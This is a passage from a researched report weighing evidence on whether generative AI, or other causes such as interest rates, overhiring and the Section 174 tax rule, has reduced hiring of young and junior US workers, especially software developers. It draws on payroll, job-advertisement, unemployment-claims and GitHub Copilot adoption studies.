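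The economists scored each occupation on automation, complementary use and overall use, and estimated how employment changed with each score while holding the other two constant. In occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on automation, a typical distance from the average, employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was 9.8 percentage points lower. The difference was 3.6 points for ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over 40. More complementary use went with slightly higher employment growth for workers over 40, by 2.4 points for ages 41 to 49, but made no clear difference for the youngest workers.

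This is the study's most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting jobs, since higher interest rates would not obviously have a larger effect on occupations in which people delegate work to Claude. When the economists repeated the analysis with later releases of the index, the estimate for the youngest workers was similar, at 8.4 points.

The scores are rough. They describe how people use Claude, and those people may not be the employers deciding whom to hire. In the March 2025 release, the occupations with the most complementary use included registered nurses and maintenance workers, whose employment depends on much besides AI. Supervisors of office staff were among the most automated occupations in that release but among the most complementary in the later ones. Either their use of AI changed within a year or the scores are very noisy.

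The economists suggest that the split by age comes from what workers know. Young workers rely more on codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, judgment gained through practice that is hard to write down. A new graduate may know a programming language well, but a model trained on its manuals can reproduce that knowledge. A developer who has run a payment system for ten years also knows which changes look harmless but would make it fail.

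To test this, the economists had an AI model rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on each kind of knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and employment of older workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The first result is no longer statistically significant once they account for the share of graduates in each occupation, so the role of codified knowledge is hard to separate from that of education in general. The second result remains significant after the same adjustment.

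### Job advertisements

Job advertisements show whom firms are looking for, which payroll records do not. *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a December 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and Girls Who Code, a nonprofit that encourages women to enter computing. Their researchers classified tens of millions of advertisements by the experience that employers asked for.

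| Experience asked for in US software-developer advertisements | Early 2022 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two years or less | 19.3% | 14.1% |
| Ten years or more | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| All other advertisements | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Beginners' share fell by 5.2 points, or just over a quarter, while the share for people with at least ten years of experience rose by 5.2 points, or almost half. The rest of the market kept the same share, so employers did not simply ask everyone for a little more experience.

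The falling share reflects fewer advertisements for beginners, not just more for other workers. According to the report, the number of entry-level developer advertisements has dropped by nearly 30% since the release of ChatGPT, although total employment of developers has grown since 2023.

Shrinidhi Rao of the Burning Glass Institute, who worked on the report, accepts that overhiring explains part of the decline. She argues that it cannot explain all of it, because advertisements for beginners have also become scarcer in jobs such as paralegal and marketing assistant. However, the timing suggests that AI did not cause all of the shift either. Advertisements asking for ten years' experience had already overtaken those for beginners by early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and few firms could have reorganised their teams around AI that quickly.

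Demand for developers as a whole has since begun to recover. *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that US software-development listings rose almost 15% between late February 2025 and October 2026, while listings in general fell 7%. Software listings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. With that level set at 100, they had risen from about 63 to 72.5, recovering roughly a quarter of the decline.

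Senior roles accounted for 71% of the growth in listings on Indeed between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%, with some jobs counted in both groups. Indeed's figures don't include the senior share of listings at the start of the period, so they don't show how much the mix changed. If senior roles already made up 65% of listings, it has hardly changed. Indeed's economist Sneha Puri says that businesses still need developers to supervise automated coding and to help clients adopt new tools, work that suits experienced people.

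The recovery weakens the case that AI is reducing the need for developers in general. Cheaper software may be attracting enough new customers to keep developers busy, as in the task framework's high-elasticity case, though a fall in interest rates would also help. The recovery also makes a slump in the whole occupation a less likely explanation for the continuing fall in young developers' employment.

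### What advertisements can and cannot show

Job advertisements can show a change in demand sooner than payroll data because employers post them before anyone starts work. They also usually state the experience required, whereas the payroll study uses age, which only approximates experience. That study counts a 35-year-old who has just retrained as a programmer as experienced. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) uses a third definition. The company, which analyses workforce data, treats the bottom two of its seven seniority levels as junior and the rest as senior, so its "senior" group includes people whom most firms would call mid-level.

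Job advertisements are a poor measure of hiring, however. One listing may lead to twenty hires or none. Large technology firms recruit many graduates through internships and university visits, so they could cut those programmes with little change in the number of listings. A firm that cannot find a senior specialist may advertise the same post for months, which inflates the senior share of listings.

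Generative AI has added a further problem, because a job advertisement now takes very little effort to write. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Wiles and Horton (2025), who found that AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they are less serious about filling. Some of the rise in software listings since 2025 may therefore not reflect more hiring.

The experience employers ask for also depends on who is looking for work. After the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, many experienced developers were available, so a firm could ask for ten years' experience for a post it would once have offered to someone with five. Beginners would then find it harder to get hired even if the work itself had not changed.

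Payroll records do not have these weaknesses, since they count people whom firms actually pay. They have other gaps, such as start-ups and job titles that employers never recorded, but these do not affect advertisements in the same way. Yet both sources show that US firms have cut back on young or inexperienced developers while keeping or adding experienced ones. The decline is therefore hard to dismiss as a measurement error, but neither source records why a firm chose not to hire.

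## How much of the fall comes from overhiring, interest rates and other causes?

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), a study of firms that bought the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, attributes at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022 to a general contraction in technical work. Economists disagree about the rest, especially about young workers, who suffer most in any hiring slump. Besides AI, the possible causes are overhiring, higher interest rates, a change in US tax law, offshoring and remote work.

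### The boom and the slump

Technology firms grew quickly during the pandemic. According to the companies' annual reports, Meta grew from about 45,000 employees at the end of 2019 to about 86,000 at the end of 2022, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, grew from about 119,000 to about 190,000. Software-development listings on Indeed rose to more than twice their pre-pandemic level by early 2022, then fell to about 63% of the pre-pandemic level by early 2025. Because 2022 was near the top of a boom, some of the fall since then would have happened without AI.

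Raymond and Dillon found that the average monthly hiring rate also fell at multinationals that never adopted Copilot, from 2.7% of staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Some of these firms may have used other AI tools, but Copilot had few rivals in the corporate market at the time.

The slump affected young people well beyond technology. Unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 rose from 5.5% in spring 2023, a 54-year low, to 8.2% in December 2025, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*.

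### How a slump empties the youngest age group

The number of young workers at a firm can fall without any dismissals, because everyone in an age group eventually grows out of it. Suppose a firm employs 100 people aged 22 to 25, with 25 at each age. Every year it hires 25 people aged 22, and 25 others turn 26 and join the next age group. If a slump cuts hiring to 20 people a year, the younger group shrinks by five people a year, reaching 80 after four years.

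| Years since hiring fell | Aged 22 | Aged 23 | Aged 24 | Aged 25 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 95 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 90 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 85 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

After four years the 22-to-25 group is 20% smaller. The 26-to-30 group hasn't shrunk, because the people moving into it were hired before the slump, and it starts to shrink only in the fifth year. A comparison of age groups would show the number of young workers falling while the number of older ones held steady, which is roughly the pattern in the Stanford payroll data. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which an occupation hires nobody for a year and its 22-to-25 group shrinks by 25% while the other groups stay level.

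The group in the example also keeps shrinking for four years after a single cut in hiring. A decline that continues into 2026 could therefore still result from decisions firms made in 2022. The delay would be shorter in practice, since young people also leave for other reasons and firms hire some of their replacements at 23 or older.

Ageing alone cannot explain why young workers in exposed occupations did worse than young workers elsewhere. Hiring must have fallen further in exposed occupations, and the dispute is about why.

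### Job postings and interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, blame interest rates. They analysed 238 million US job postings from September 2019 to August 2025, using the same exposure scores as the Stanford team. Postings for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates, and dropped sharply during the rest of the year, although ChatGPT wasn't released until November. They think young workers' employment fell after ChatGPT's release because firms had already cut hiring and were no longer replacing people who left.

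They also doubt that firms could have replaced junior staff with AI so quickly. Almost half of the decline among young software developers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not let other companies build ChatGPT's model into their software until March 2023, and it launched a business version with privacy guarantees that August. In late 2023, fewer than 6% of large US firms told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services.

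Higher interest rates could hit AI-exposed occupations hardest because of the industries they are in. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with fewer than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Firms in these industries often pay staff now to earn revenue years later, and higher rates make that revenue worth less today. A million dollars due in ten years is worth about $905,000 at an interest rate of 1% and about $614,000 at 5%. Training a beginner is a similar investment, so higher rates also give firms a reason to cut junior hiring first.

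The pair report that junior and senior postings in exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, and that junior postings stabilised sooner. This fits poorly with the Burning Glass Institute's finding that beginners' share of developer postings fell by about a quarter. The two analyses cover different occupations and define seniority differently, so both could be right if the shift towards experienced people has been stronger among developers than in other exposed work.

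*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) measures jobs' exposure to AI by having a language model list the tasks in 9.4 million US postings and judge which ones generative AI could speed up substantially. Employers began to shift hiring away from exposed jobs after the third quarter of 2023, and did so earlier for senior posts than for junior ones. That timing fits the arrival of business versions of AI tools, but also the peak in interest rates.

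### The Stanford team's answer on interest rates

Zens and colleagues (2020) estimated how employment in each occupation responds to changes in interest rates. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the study's finding that higher rates do more harm to workers whose tasks are easy to automate. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a reply published in February, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used the study's underlying data and found that occupations more exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI.

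In the August 2026 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by adjusting for each in turn. The table shows how much less employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew from November 2022 to June 2026 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The two columns use different sets of firms.

| Adjustment | Firms with records since 2018, in percentage points | Firms with records since 2021, in percentage points |
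|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote work and degrees together | −8.0 | −5.1 |
| Computer occupations left out | not reported | −19.0 |
| Technology firms left out | not reported | −16.6 |

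Adjusting for interest rates changes little. But the estimates by Zens and colleagues come from before 2020, mostly reflect goods-producing industries, and do not separate young workers from old. They may therefore miss the effect that matters most here, which is how cheap borrowing helped software firms expand in 2021.

Leaving out technology firms is a more direct test, since they had the biggest boom. It reduces the gap by only about a seventh. A slump confined to technology therefore cannot explain most of the gap across the economy, though it could explain much of the fall in the number of young workers at technology firms.

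The team's other main argument is that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked and started to fall. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the youngest age group can keep shrinking for years after hiring drops. It will become stronger if the gap is still widening in 2027, when almost everyone hired at 22 before the slump will have aged out of the group.

The February reply also accepted that the decline within firms became significant only in 2024. Iscenko and Curto Millet's explanation is therefore good for 2022 and 2023 but much less certain for the years since.

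### Unemployment claims and first jobs

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, reached a similar conclusion about timing from different data. They used monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker was claiming benefits in each of 22 broad occupation groups in each state. Workers in exposed occupations are usually 20% to 80% less likely to be claiming benefits than other workers. That gap began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters from 2023 to 2025.

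The risk in exposed occupations levelled off after ChatGPT's launch. Frank and colleagues also found that the advantage shrank as the Federal Reserve's main rate rose. When they left interest rates out of their model, the period after the launch seemed to have a large effect on exposed occupations, but the effect became insignificant once they included rates. Studies that treat November 2022 as the start of an experiment may therefore mistake the effect of interest rates for that of AI. However, the Fed's rate rose above 3% only once between 2015 and 2025, while AI tools were spreading, so the model has little information to separate the two effects.

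The main limitation is that unemployment claims mostly cover people who have lost a job, and graduates looking for their first one often cannot claim. The Stanford team traced the fall in young workers' employment to reduced hiring, which would hardly appear in these records, so the two results are compatible.

Frank and colleagues studied new graduates using 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They scored each graduating class on how well it did at getting exposed jobs compared with jobs in general. For example, a class that took 10% of all the jobs graduates started in a given month but only 8% of the most exposed ones would score −20% for that month. The classes of 2021 and 2022 scored lower than those of 2013 to 2020, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT was released.

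For the class of 2021, the fall appeared within months of graduation, before interest rates rose. Neither AI nor monetary policy explains this timing well. Recent graduates were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs of all kinds, so the problem seems broader than exposure to AI.

Some of the team's other results are more consistent with AI playing a part. Before December 2022, first jobs in occupations more exposed to AI paid noticeably more, and afterwards that advantage was about 70% smaller. The salaries are estimates by Revelio Labs, and a slump in technology could also have caused the drop. In a few states, including California and Washington, unemployment risk for computer workers did rise after ChatGPT's launch. Both states are centres of the technology industry, and Frank and colleagues accept that timing alone cannot rule out AI as a cause there. Similarly, in the Stanford payroll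 data, young workers' jobs in exposed occupations fell most in the states where people use Claude most.

All these timing arguments assume that firms respond only to the AI they already have, but firms may also respond to the AI they expect. Axios reports that an IT services firm told the Federal Reserve it had paused hiring while it considered using AI instead. But in a randomised experiment that Frank and colleagues cite, employers who saw evidence of what AI could do became more convinced that it could automate office work and still did not change their hiring plans.

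### The pandemic's effect on exposed jobs

The Stanford team concedes that employment in exposed and less exposed occupations was already diverging before ChatGPT. Young workers in exposed jobs did much better than others in the first months of the pandemic, when many people in hands-on jobs could not work. Their relative employment rose to about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points, so roughly 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier gain.

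By November 2022, young workers in exposed jobs had fallen back to about their pre-pandemic position, and the remaining 17 points of the fall came afterwards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped at that level.

A firm that recruited too many graduates in 2021 could spend several years hiring fewer than usual, until it had enough work for its staff. Those recruits would now be in their late twenties, so the 26-to-30 group in exposed jobs should have grown unusually fast. Instead, it has grown about 5 points less than the same age group in the least exposed jobs, though given the margin of error, the true difference could be zero. This is some evidence against overhiring as the main cause of the recent fall, at least across exposed occupations as a whole.

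### Education

Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees weakens the case for AI more than any other adjustment. It halves the gap among firms with records since 2018, to 9.1 points. Among firms with records since 2021, it cuts the gap by more than two-thirds, and the remainder could be due to chance.

Adjusting for the share of graduates gives a smaller estimate of AI's effect, and the researchers suggest two possible reasons. Generative AI may be best at the codified knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure. Or something else, such as lost schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates, in which case the smaller estimate is better. The researchers treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

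The data cannot easily settle the question because hardly any graduate work has low enough exposure to AI to serve as a comparison. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. In occupations where most workers have degrees, employment of young people has fallen at all levels of exposure, with only small differences between them. In occupations with few graduates, employment of young people has fallen in the most exposed jobs and risen in the least exposed, which poor schooling in graduate professions would not explain.

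The size of the gap also depends on the data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey of households. The figures were much closer in professional, information and financial services, the industries most like technology, at 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. Most of the overall difference between the sources comes from education, health and public administration, and a change in how the Census Bureau estimates migration may account for some of it. The payroll figures may therefore exaggerate the gap for the whole economy, but probably not for office industries like technology.

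### The US tax rule on software costs

Until 2022, US companies could deduct the full cost of research and development, including software developers' pay, from their taxable profit in the year they spent the money. Section 174 of the tax code then required them to spread the deduction for domestic research over six years, with 10% in the first year, 20% in each of the next four and 10% in the sixth.

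The Pragmatic Engineer's *Will US companies hire fewer engineers due to Section 174?* gives the example of a firm that earns $1 million a year and pays five engineers $200,000 each, so it breaks even. Its taxable profit was zero in 2021 and $900,000 in 2022. The table shows how the example continues if nothing else changes and the firm pays the 21% corporate tax rate.

| Year | Deduction | Taxable profit | Tax |
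|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 2022 | $100,000 | $900,000 | $189,000 |
| 2023 | $300,000 | $700,000 | $147,000 |
| 2024 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $105,000 |
| 2025 | $700,000 | $300,000 | $63,000 |
| 2026 | $900,000 | $100,000 | $21,000 |
| 2027 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

A small firm without savings might have to dismiss an engineer to pay the first tax bill. The burden shrinks each year as deductions from earlier years' salaries accumulate, so most of the harm to established firms should have come in 2022 and 2023. A firm that kept adding engineers would be affected for longer, because it can deduct only 10% of each new salary in the first year.

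Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025), in *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*, measured the rule's effect on listed companies. The rule first applied to financial years that began in 2022, so it reached companies whose year ended in December before those whose year ended in September, October or November. Comparing the two groups, they found that the rule reduced research spending by about 4.5% on average and by 11.6% at the most research-intensive companies. Companies short of cash cut research spending, while the others mostly maintained it and saved on share buybacks and equipment instead. The giant technology firms had plenty of cash, so the rule explains cuts at smaller companies better than cuts at those firms.

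These figures measure spending, not jobs. Frank and colleagues knew of no peer-reviewed estimate of the rule's effect on employment. The consultancy EY (2019), working for an industry coalition, forecast that the rule would mean 23,400 fewer research jobs in each of its first five years, counting the same jobs each year. Even if all of them were software developers' jobs, the loss would be less than 2% of US developer jobs. The coalition wanted Congress to drop the rule, so it had no reason to understate the loss.

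In 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States, according to its Joint Economic Committee. If the tax rule had been a main cause of the fall in junior hiring, hiring should have recovered somewhat after the rule ended. But the Stanford team's measure of the shortfall in young workers kept growing until at least June 2026, although firms may take more than a year to rebuild graduate recruitment. The shortfall also remains in occupations outside computing, where few workers do research, which is further evidence against the tax rule as a main cause. The Pragmatic Engineer concludes that the rule may have reduced hiring of engineers from 2023 to 2025 but probably wasn't the main cause, and gives more weight to the end of near-zero interest rates.

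### Offshoring and remote work

Firms might also have stopped hiring juniors in the United States because they could hire them more cheaply abroad. Tax law has discouraged this. Companies must spread the deduction for foreign research over 15 years, a rule the 2025 reversal left in place, according to the Tax Foundation, a think tank. Raymond and Dillon found no sign that firms that adopted Copilot shifted hiring to India.

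The Stanford team also looked at occupations that are hard to do from home, and so hard to move abroad, such as bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks. Young workers in those more exposed to AI still did worse than those in the less exposed ones, so offshoring cannot be the whole explanation.

Remote work could hurt beginners even if no jobs move abroad. New staff learn much of their job from colleagues nearby, and a firm whose experienced people work from home may decide that training a graduate is too much trouble. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford discuss a 2026 study by Lambert and Schindler, which found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakens considerably after accounting for remote work. But when the Stanford team followed that study's method as closely as possible on payroll data, exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires.

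The two teams used different data. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job postings and identified juniors by the seniority level of each role, while the Stanford team identified them by age. Remote work and AI also affect many of the same occupations, and firms that adopted one were more likely to adopt the other. Each team can show, at most, whether remote work or AI better predicts the fall.

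### Earlier downturns

If an ordinary slump can produce the current pattern, earlier slumps should show it too. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) looked for it after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. They ranked industries by how exposed their mix of occupations is to today's AI, and compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44 using the government's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which come from employer records.

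The table gives changes in employment in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes and can be added and subtracted. The bottom row is the difference in employment change between young workers in exposed industries and those in other industries, minus the same difference for older workers.

| Group | After 2001 | After 2008–2009 | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
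| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Gap for young workers in exposed industries | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

Today's gap is about the same size as the gaps in 2001 and 2008, when generative AI was not available. Young people in these industries evidently do badly whenever office employers stop hiring, so the size of today's gap is not by itself evidence that AI is a cause.

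Older workers in exposed industries lost jobs in both earlier downturns, but this time their employment has held up. In ordinary periods between 2004 and 2019, the gap usually stayed between −8.4 and +8.3. The current gap is as large as the gaps after two recessions, though there has been no recession this time. Interest rates could still explain this if firms in 2022 froze hiring instead of dismissing people, which would spare older workers and produce much the same figures.

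Meng and Chen also tested whether AI exposure distinguished the affected industries. They reassigned the exposure labels at random 999 times and recalculated the gap each time. A gap as large as the real one almost never appeared when they shuffled labels across all industries, but it appeared about 12% of the time when they shuffled only within broad sectors. The gap could therefore come from sectors such as finance or information as a whole, rather than from the industries within them that are most exposed to AI.

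The timing of the gap differs between Meng and Chen's two sources. The employer records are consistent with a gap that has widened steadily since 2023, averaging 7.6 log points up to mid-2025 and 15.6 in the second half of that year. In the government's monthly household survey, the gap was close to zero until June 2025 and averaged 12.7 log points between then and September 2026. A gap that opened only in mid-2025 would fit the spread of coding agents better than it would fit interest rates, which had been falling since the previous autumn. But the survey includes few young workers, and its gap shrinks to about 2 log points when Meng and Chen give every combination of occupation and state equal weight.

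## What happens to hiring when a firm adopts AI tools?

Large firms hired fewer technical workers after buying GitHub Copilot, and the drop was mainly among junior software engineers. The firms did not lose noticeably more of their existing staff. Raymond and Dillon estimate that buying Copilot cut a firm's technical hiring by 29%, though the margin of error is wide. Their study is the best evidence so far that AI itself has reduced junior hiring. Most other studies of adopters compare them with firms whose hiring was already following a different trend.

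### Adopters were different before they adopted

Raymond and Dillon studied 5,414 multinational firms that already used GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing, reviewing and releasing code. GitHub's records show which firms bought Copilot and when. By June 2025, 62% had bought it. The table compares the firms before companies could buy Copilot.

| Before Copilot's launch | Firms that later bought it | Firms that did not |
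|---|---|---|
| Average number of staff | 10,754 | 4,218 |
| Software engineers as a share of staff | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Juniors as a share of staff | 57.7% | 62.8% |
| New hires per month, as a share of staff | 2.80% | 2.15% |
| Growth in staff, September 2021 to September 2022 | 10.5% | 5.4% |

Firms that later adopted AI had increased hiring more than the others during the pandemic boom, so their hiring had further to fall. When Raymond and Dillon simply compared the two groups before and after November 2022, technical hiring at adopters fell by about 10% relative to the others, while their technical headcount rose by about 7%. The comparison would therefore suggest that AI destroys jobs or creates them, depending on whether a researcher had only hiring data or only headcount data.

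Two hypothetical firms show how both results can appear without any effect from AI. Each starts 2021 with 1,000 technical workers and loses 250 a year. The firm that later adopts AI hires 400 people in 2021, and the other hires 250. From 2022 on, both hire 250 a year. The adopter's hiring has dropped by 38% while the other firm's has not changed, but the adopter still has 1,150 workers, compared with 1,000 at the other firm.

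### Firms that advertised for AI integrators

Few researchers can see what software a firm buys, so the Harvard economists Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked for firms that were recruiting people to build generative AI into their work. They began with 198.8 million US job advertisements posted since 2021, of which about 603,000 contained a term such as "ChatGPT" or "large language model". Using a language model, they picked out about 132,000 of these that were for what they call GenAI integrators, such as a developer who connects AI models to a company's existing systems. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such advertisement, as 10,433 of their 281,111 firms had by March 2025.

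The study then used LinkedIn profiles, collected by Revelio Labs, to count each firm's junior and senior staff from 2015. Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% below the level implied by the trend at other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters than at other firms for years and continued to do so. These figures come from the May 2026 version of the study. In that version, the fall was also about 7% larger for juniors in the occupations most exposed to AI than for those in the least exposed.

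Firms that adopted AI tools hired about 4 fewer juniors per quarter after the start of 2023, relative to other firms. Junior separations also fell, by about 1 per quarter, so the decline in junior employment came from reduced hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this drop in hiring as an 80% reduction, but their baseline of 5.06 junior hires per quarter seems to be the average for all firms, most of them much smaller than the adopters. Adopters hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so their reduction was closer to 27%.

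Even that figure may partly reflect differences in firm size. If every firm cut junior hiring by 25%, an adopter that used to hire 15 juniors a quarter would hire 3.75 fewer, and a typical non-adopter that used to hire 4 would hire 1 fewer. The difference would be 2.75 hires, although AI played no part. The 9% fall in junior employment does not have this problem because it is based on percentage changes.

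Job advertisements give some direct evidence of substitution. In a sample of 1,000 firms, adopters dropped the tasks most exposed to AI from their advertisements for junior jobs more than other firms did, and showed no such pattern for senior jobs. The result for juniors is borderline statistically significant.

The fall also depended on where juniors had studied. Hosseini and Lichtinger had an AI model rate universities from 1, for the Ivy League and other elite institutions, to 5, for the least selective. Employment fell most for graduates of the middle tier and least for those from the top and bottom tiers. Exposure to AI may explain part of this, since graduates of the least selective universities worked in the least exposed jobs. But graduates of elite universities worked in the most exposed jobs, and their employment still fell less than the middle tier's. Employers may value something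 in them that AI does not supply, or may have protected their most prestigious recruitment programmes. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

### How much of that result is selection?

Firms that advertise for AI integrators differ from other firms in much the same way as Copilot's buyers do. They had 546 employees on average, compared with 108 at other firms, and 24% of the adopters were in the information sector, compared with 6% of other firms. If overhiring or higher interest rates hurt large technology firms most, junior employment at adopters would have fallen even without AI.

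To try to rule this out, Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes anything that affects the whole firm equally, and let juniors and seniors in each industry follow their own trends. The gap was still about 9%. They also found that adopters had not reacted more strongly than other firms to surprise interest-rate changes between 2015 and 2021. That is reassuring about ordinary rate changes, but the Federal Reserve's main rate never went above 2.5% in those years, less than half its 2023 peak.

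The timing is harder to explain, because junior employment at the adopters started to fall in the first quarter of 2023, before most of them had advertised for an integrator. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over. IBM's chief executive, for example, said in May 2023 that the company expected to pause hiring for some roles because AI could replace about 7,800 jobs in the coming years. Hosseini and Lichtinger cannot test this explanation with their data, and the decline may instead have come from some other shock to the kind of firm that later became interested in AI.

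They therefore also lined firms up by the date each first advertised for an integrator. Junior employment showed no unusual movement in the two years before that date, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after two years. A single national shock would not easily produce this pattern, since firms adopted at different times. But each firm chose when to adopt, and a company under pressure to cut costs might stop recruiting graduates and turn to AI in the same year for the same reason.

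Job advertisements from before ChatGPT give another reason for caution. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found that in occupations exposed to AI, advertisements for juniors fell considerably more than those for seniors. But the gap opened in 2021–22, and its trend did not change when ChatGPT appeared. The difference that a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to ChatGPT disappeared once they controlled for how easily people could do each job remotely. They studied occupations rather than firms that adopted AI, so their result does not directly contradict Hosseini and Lichtinger's. But headcount responds to hiring with a delay, so a gap in advertisements that opened in 2022 could look like a sudden break in employment in 2023.

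### Contract reviews as a natural experiment

The ideal study would pick firms at random and make them adopt AI at different times. Raymond and Dillon found something close to that in corporate purchasing rules. Developers at a large company usually cannot install a new tool on their own. Legal, security and purchasing staff first have to check the supplier, agree on how it will protect the company's code and negotiate a price. Coordinating them for one product takes effort.

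Every firm in the sample already had a contract with GitHub and reviewed it with GitHub's sales staff about once a year. These reviews made it easier to add Copilot because the people needed for the decision were already meeting. In December 2022, a month before it began selling Copilot to companies, GitHub recorded the date of each firm's next review, so no firm could have chosen its date with Copilot in mind.

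Economists call such a date an instrumental variable because it affects whether a firm adopts AI at a given time but should affect hiring only through adoption. This let Raymond and Dillon compare firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting for theirs, instead of comparing firms keen on AI with firms sceptical of it.

The method works only if the reviews prompted firms to buy Copilot. Before their review, about 4% of firms without Copilot bought it each month, and the rate jumped in the month of the review. Twelve months after the review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs.

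The comparison also requires early and late firms to be alike. Firms with reviews in the first half of 2023 closely resembled the rest in hiring, departures, industry and share of juniors. They were larger, though, because GitHub's sales staff tended to sign up their biggest customers early in the calendar year, and later reviews fell in the same months. When Raymond and Dillon allowed firms of different sizes and industries to follow different trends, the estimates hardly changed.

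### From 7.6% to 29%

Twelve months after a review, firms were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers per month than firms still waiting for one. Technical workers here include people who build, test, secure or support software. The gap began to appear about five months after the review and was statistically significant only in the eleventh and twelfth months.

The 7.6% fall in hiring understates Copilot's effect on the firms that bought it because of the review. Most reviewed firms either would have bought Copilot anyway or still did not have it a year later. If a review affects hiring only by leading firms to buy Copilot, the whole fall comes from the roughly one-fifth of firms that bought it for that reason. Dividing the fall in hiring by the increase in adoption gives the effect on those firms.

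Raymond and Dillon base their headline figure on quarterly data, which give slightly different numbers. Changes in hiring are in log points.

| Quarters after the review | Change in technical hiring at reviewed firms | Increase in the share of firms with Copilot | Change in hiring divided by increase in adoption | Implied change at firms that the review persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.021 | 0.057 | −0.365 | −31% |
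| 2 | −0.050 | 0.107 | −0.467 | −37% |
| 3 | −0.063 | 0.161 | −0.391 | −32% |
| 4 | −0.073 | 0.215 | −0.340 | −29% |

A change of −0.340 log points means multiplying by e^(−0.340), which is 0.71, so hiring falls by 29%.

Before Copilot, the average firm hired about 55 technical workers a quarter. A year after the review, the estimates imply about 51 at the average reviewed firm and about 39 at a firm that the review persuaded. These figures are consistent, because if 21.5% of firms hire 39 people and the other 78.5% still hire 55, the average is 51.6.

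Dividing by a small number also magnifies any error. The 95% confidence interval for the 29% fall runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise, so the quarterly data alone are consistent with Copilot having no effect. The monthly data give a larger fall, of about 34%. The case for a real effect depends more on the significant 7.6% result in the monthly data and on where in the firms hiring fell than on the size of the 29% estimate.

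The estimate also applies only to firms that a review persuaded to buy Copilot. Firms that rushed to buy it may have had bigger plans for it, and firms that still had not bought it by 2025 may have had little use for it. Hiring in both groups could respond differently.

### Fewer openings and no rise in departures

Firms adjusted by hiring less. Separations among technical staff were 2.9% higher a year after the review, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 12%. Advertised technical openings were about 14% lower, a marginally significant difference. Openings did not take longer to fill, so firms seem to have wanted fewer people rather than struggled to find people with new AI skills.

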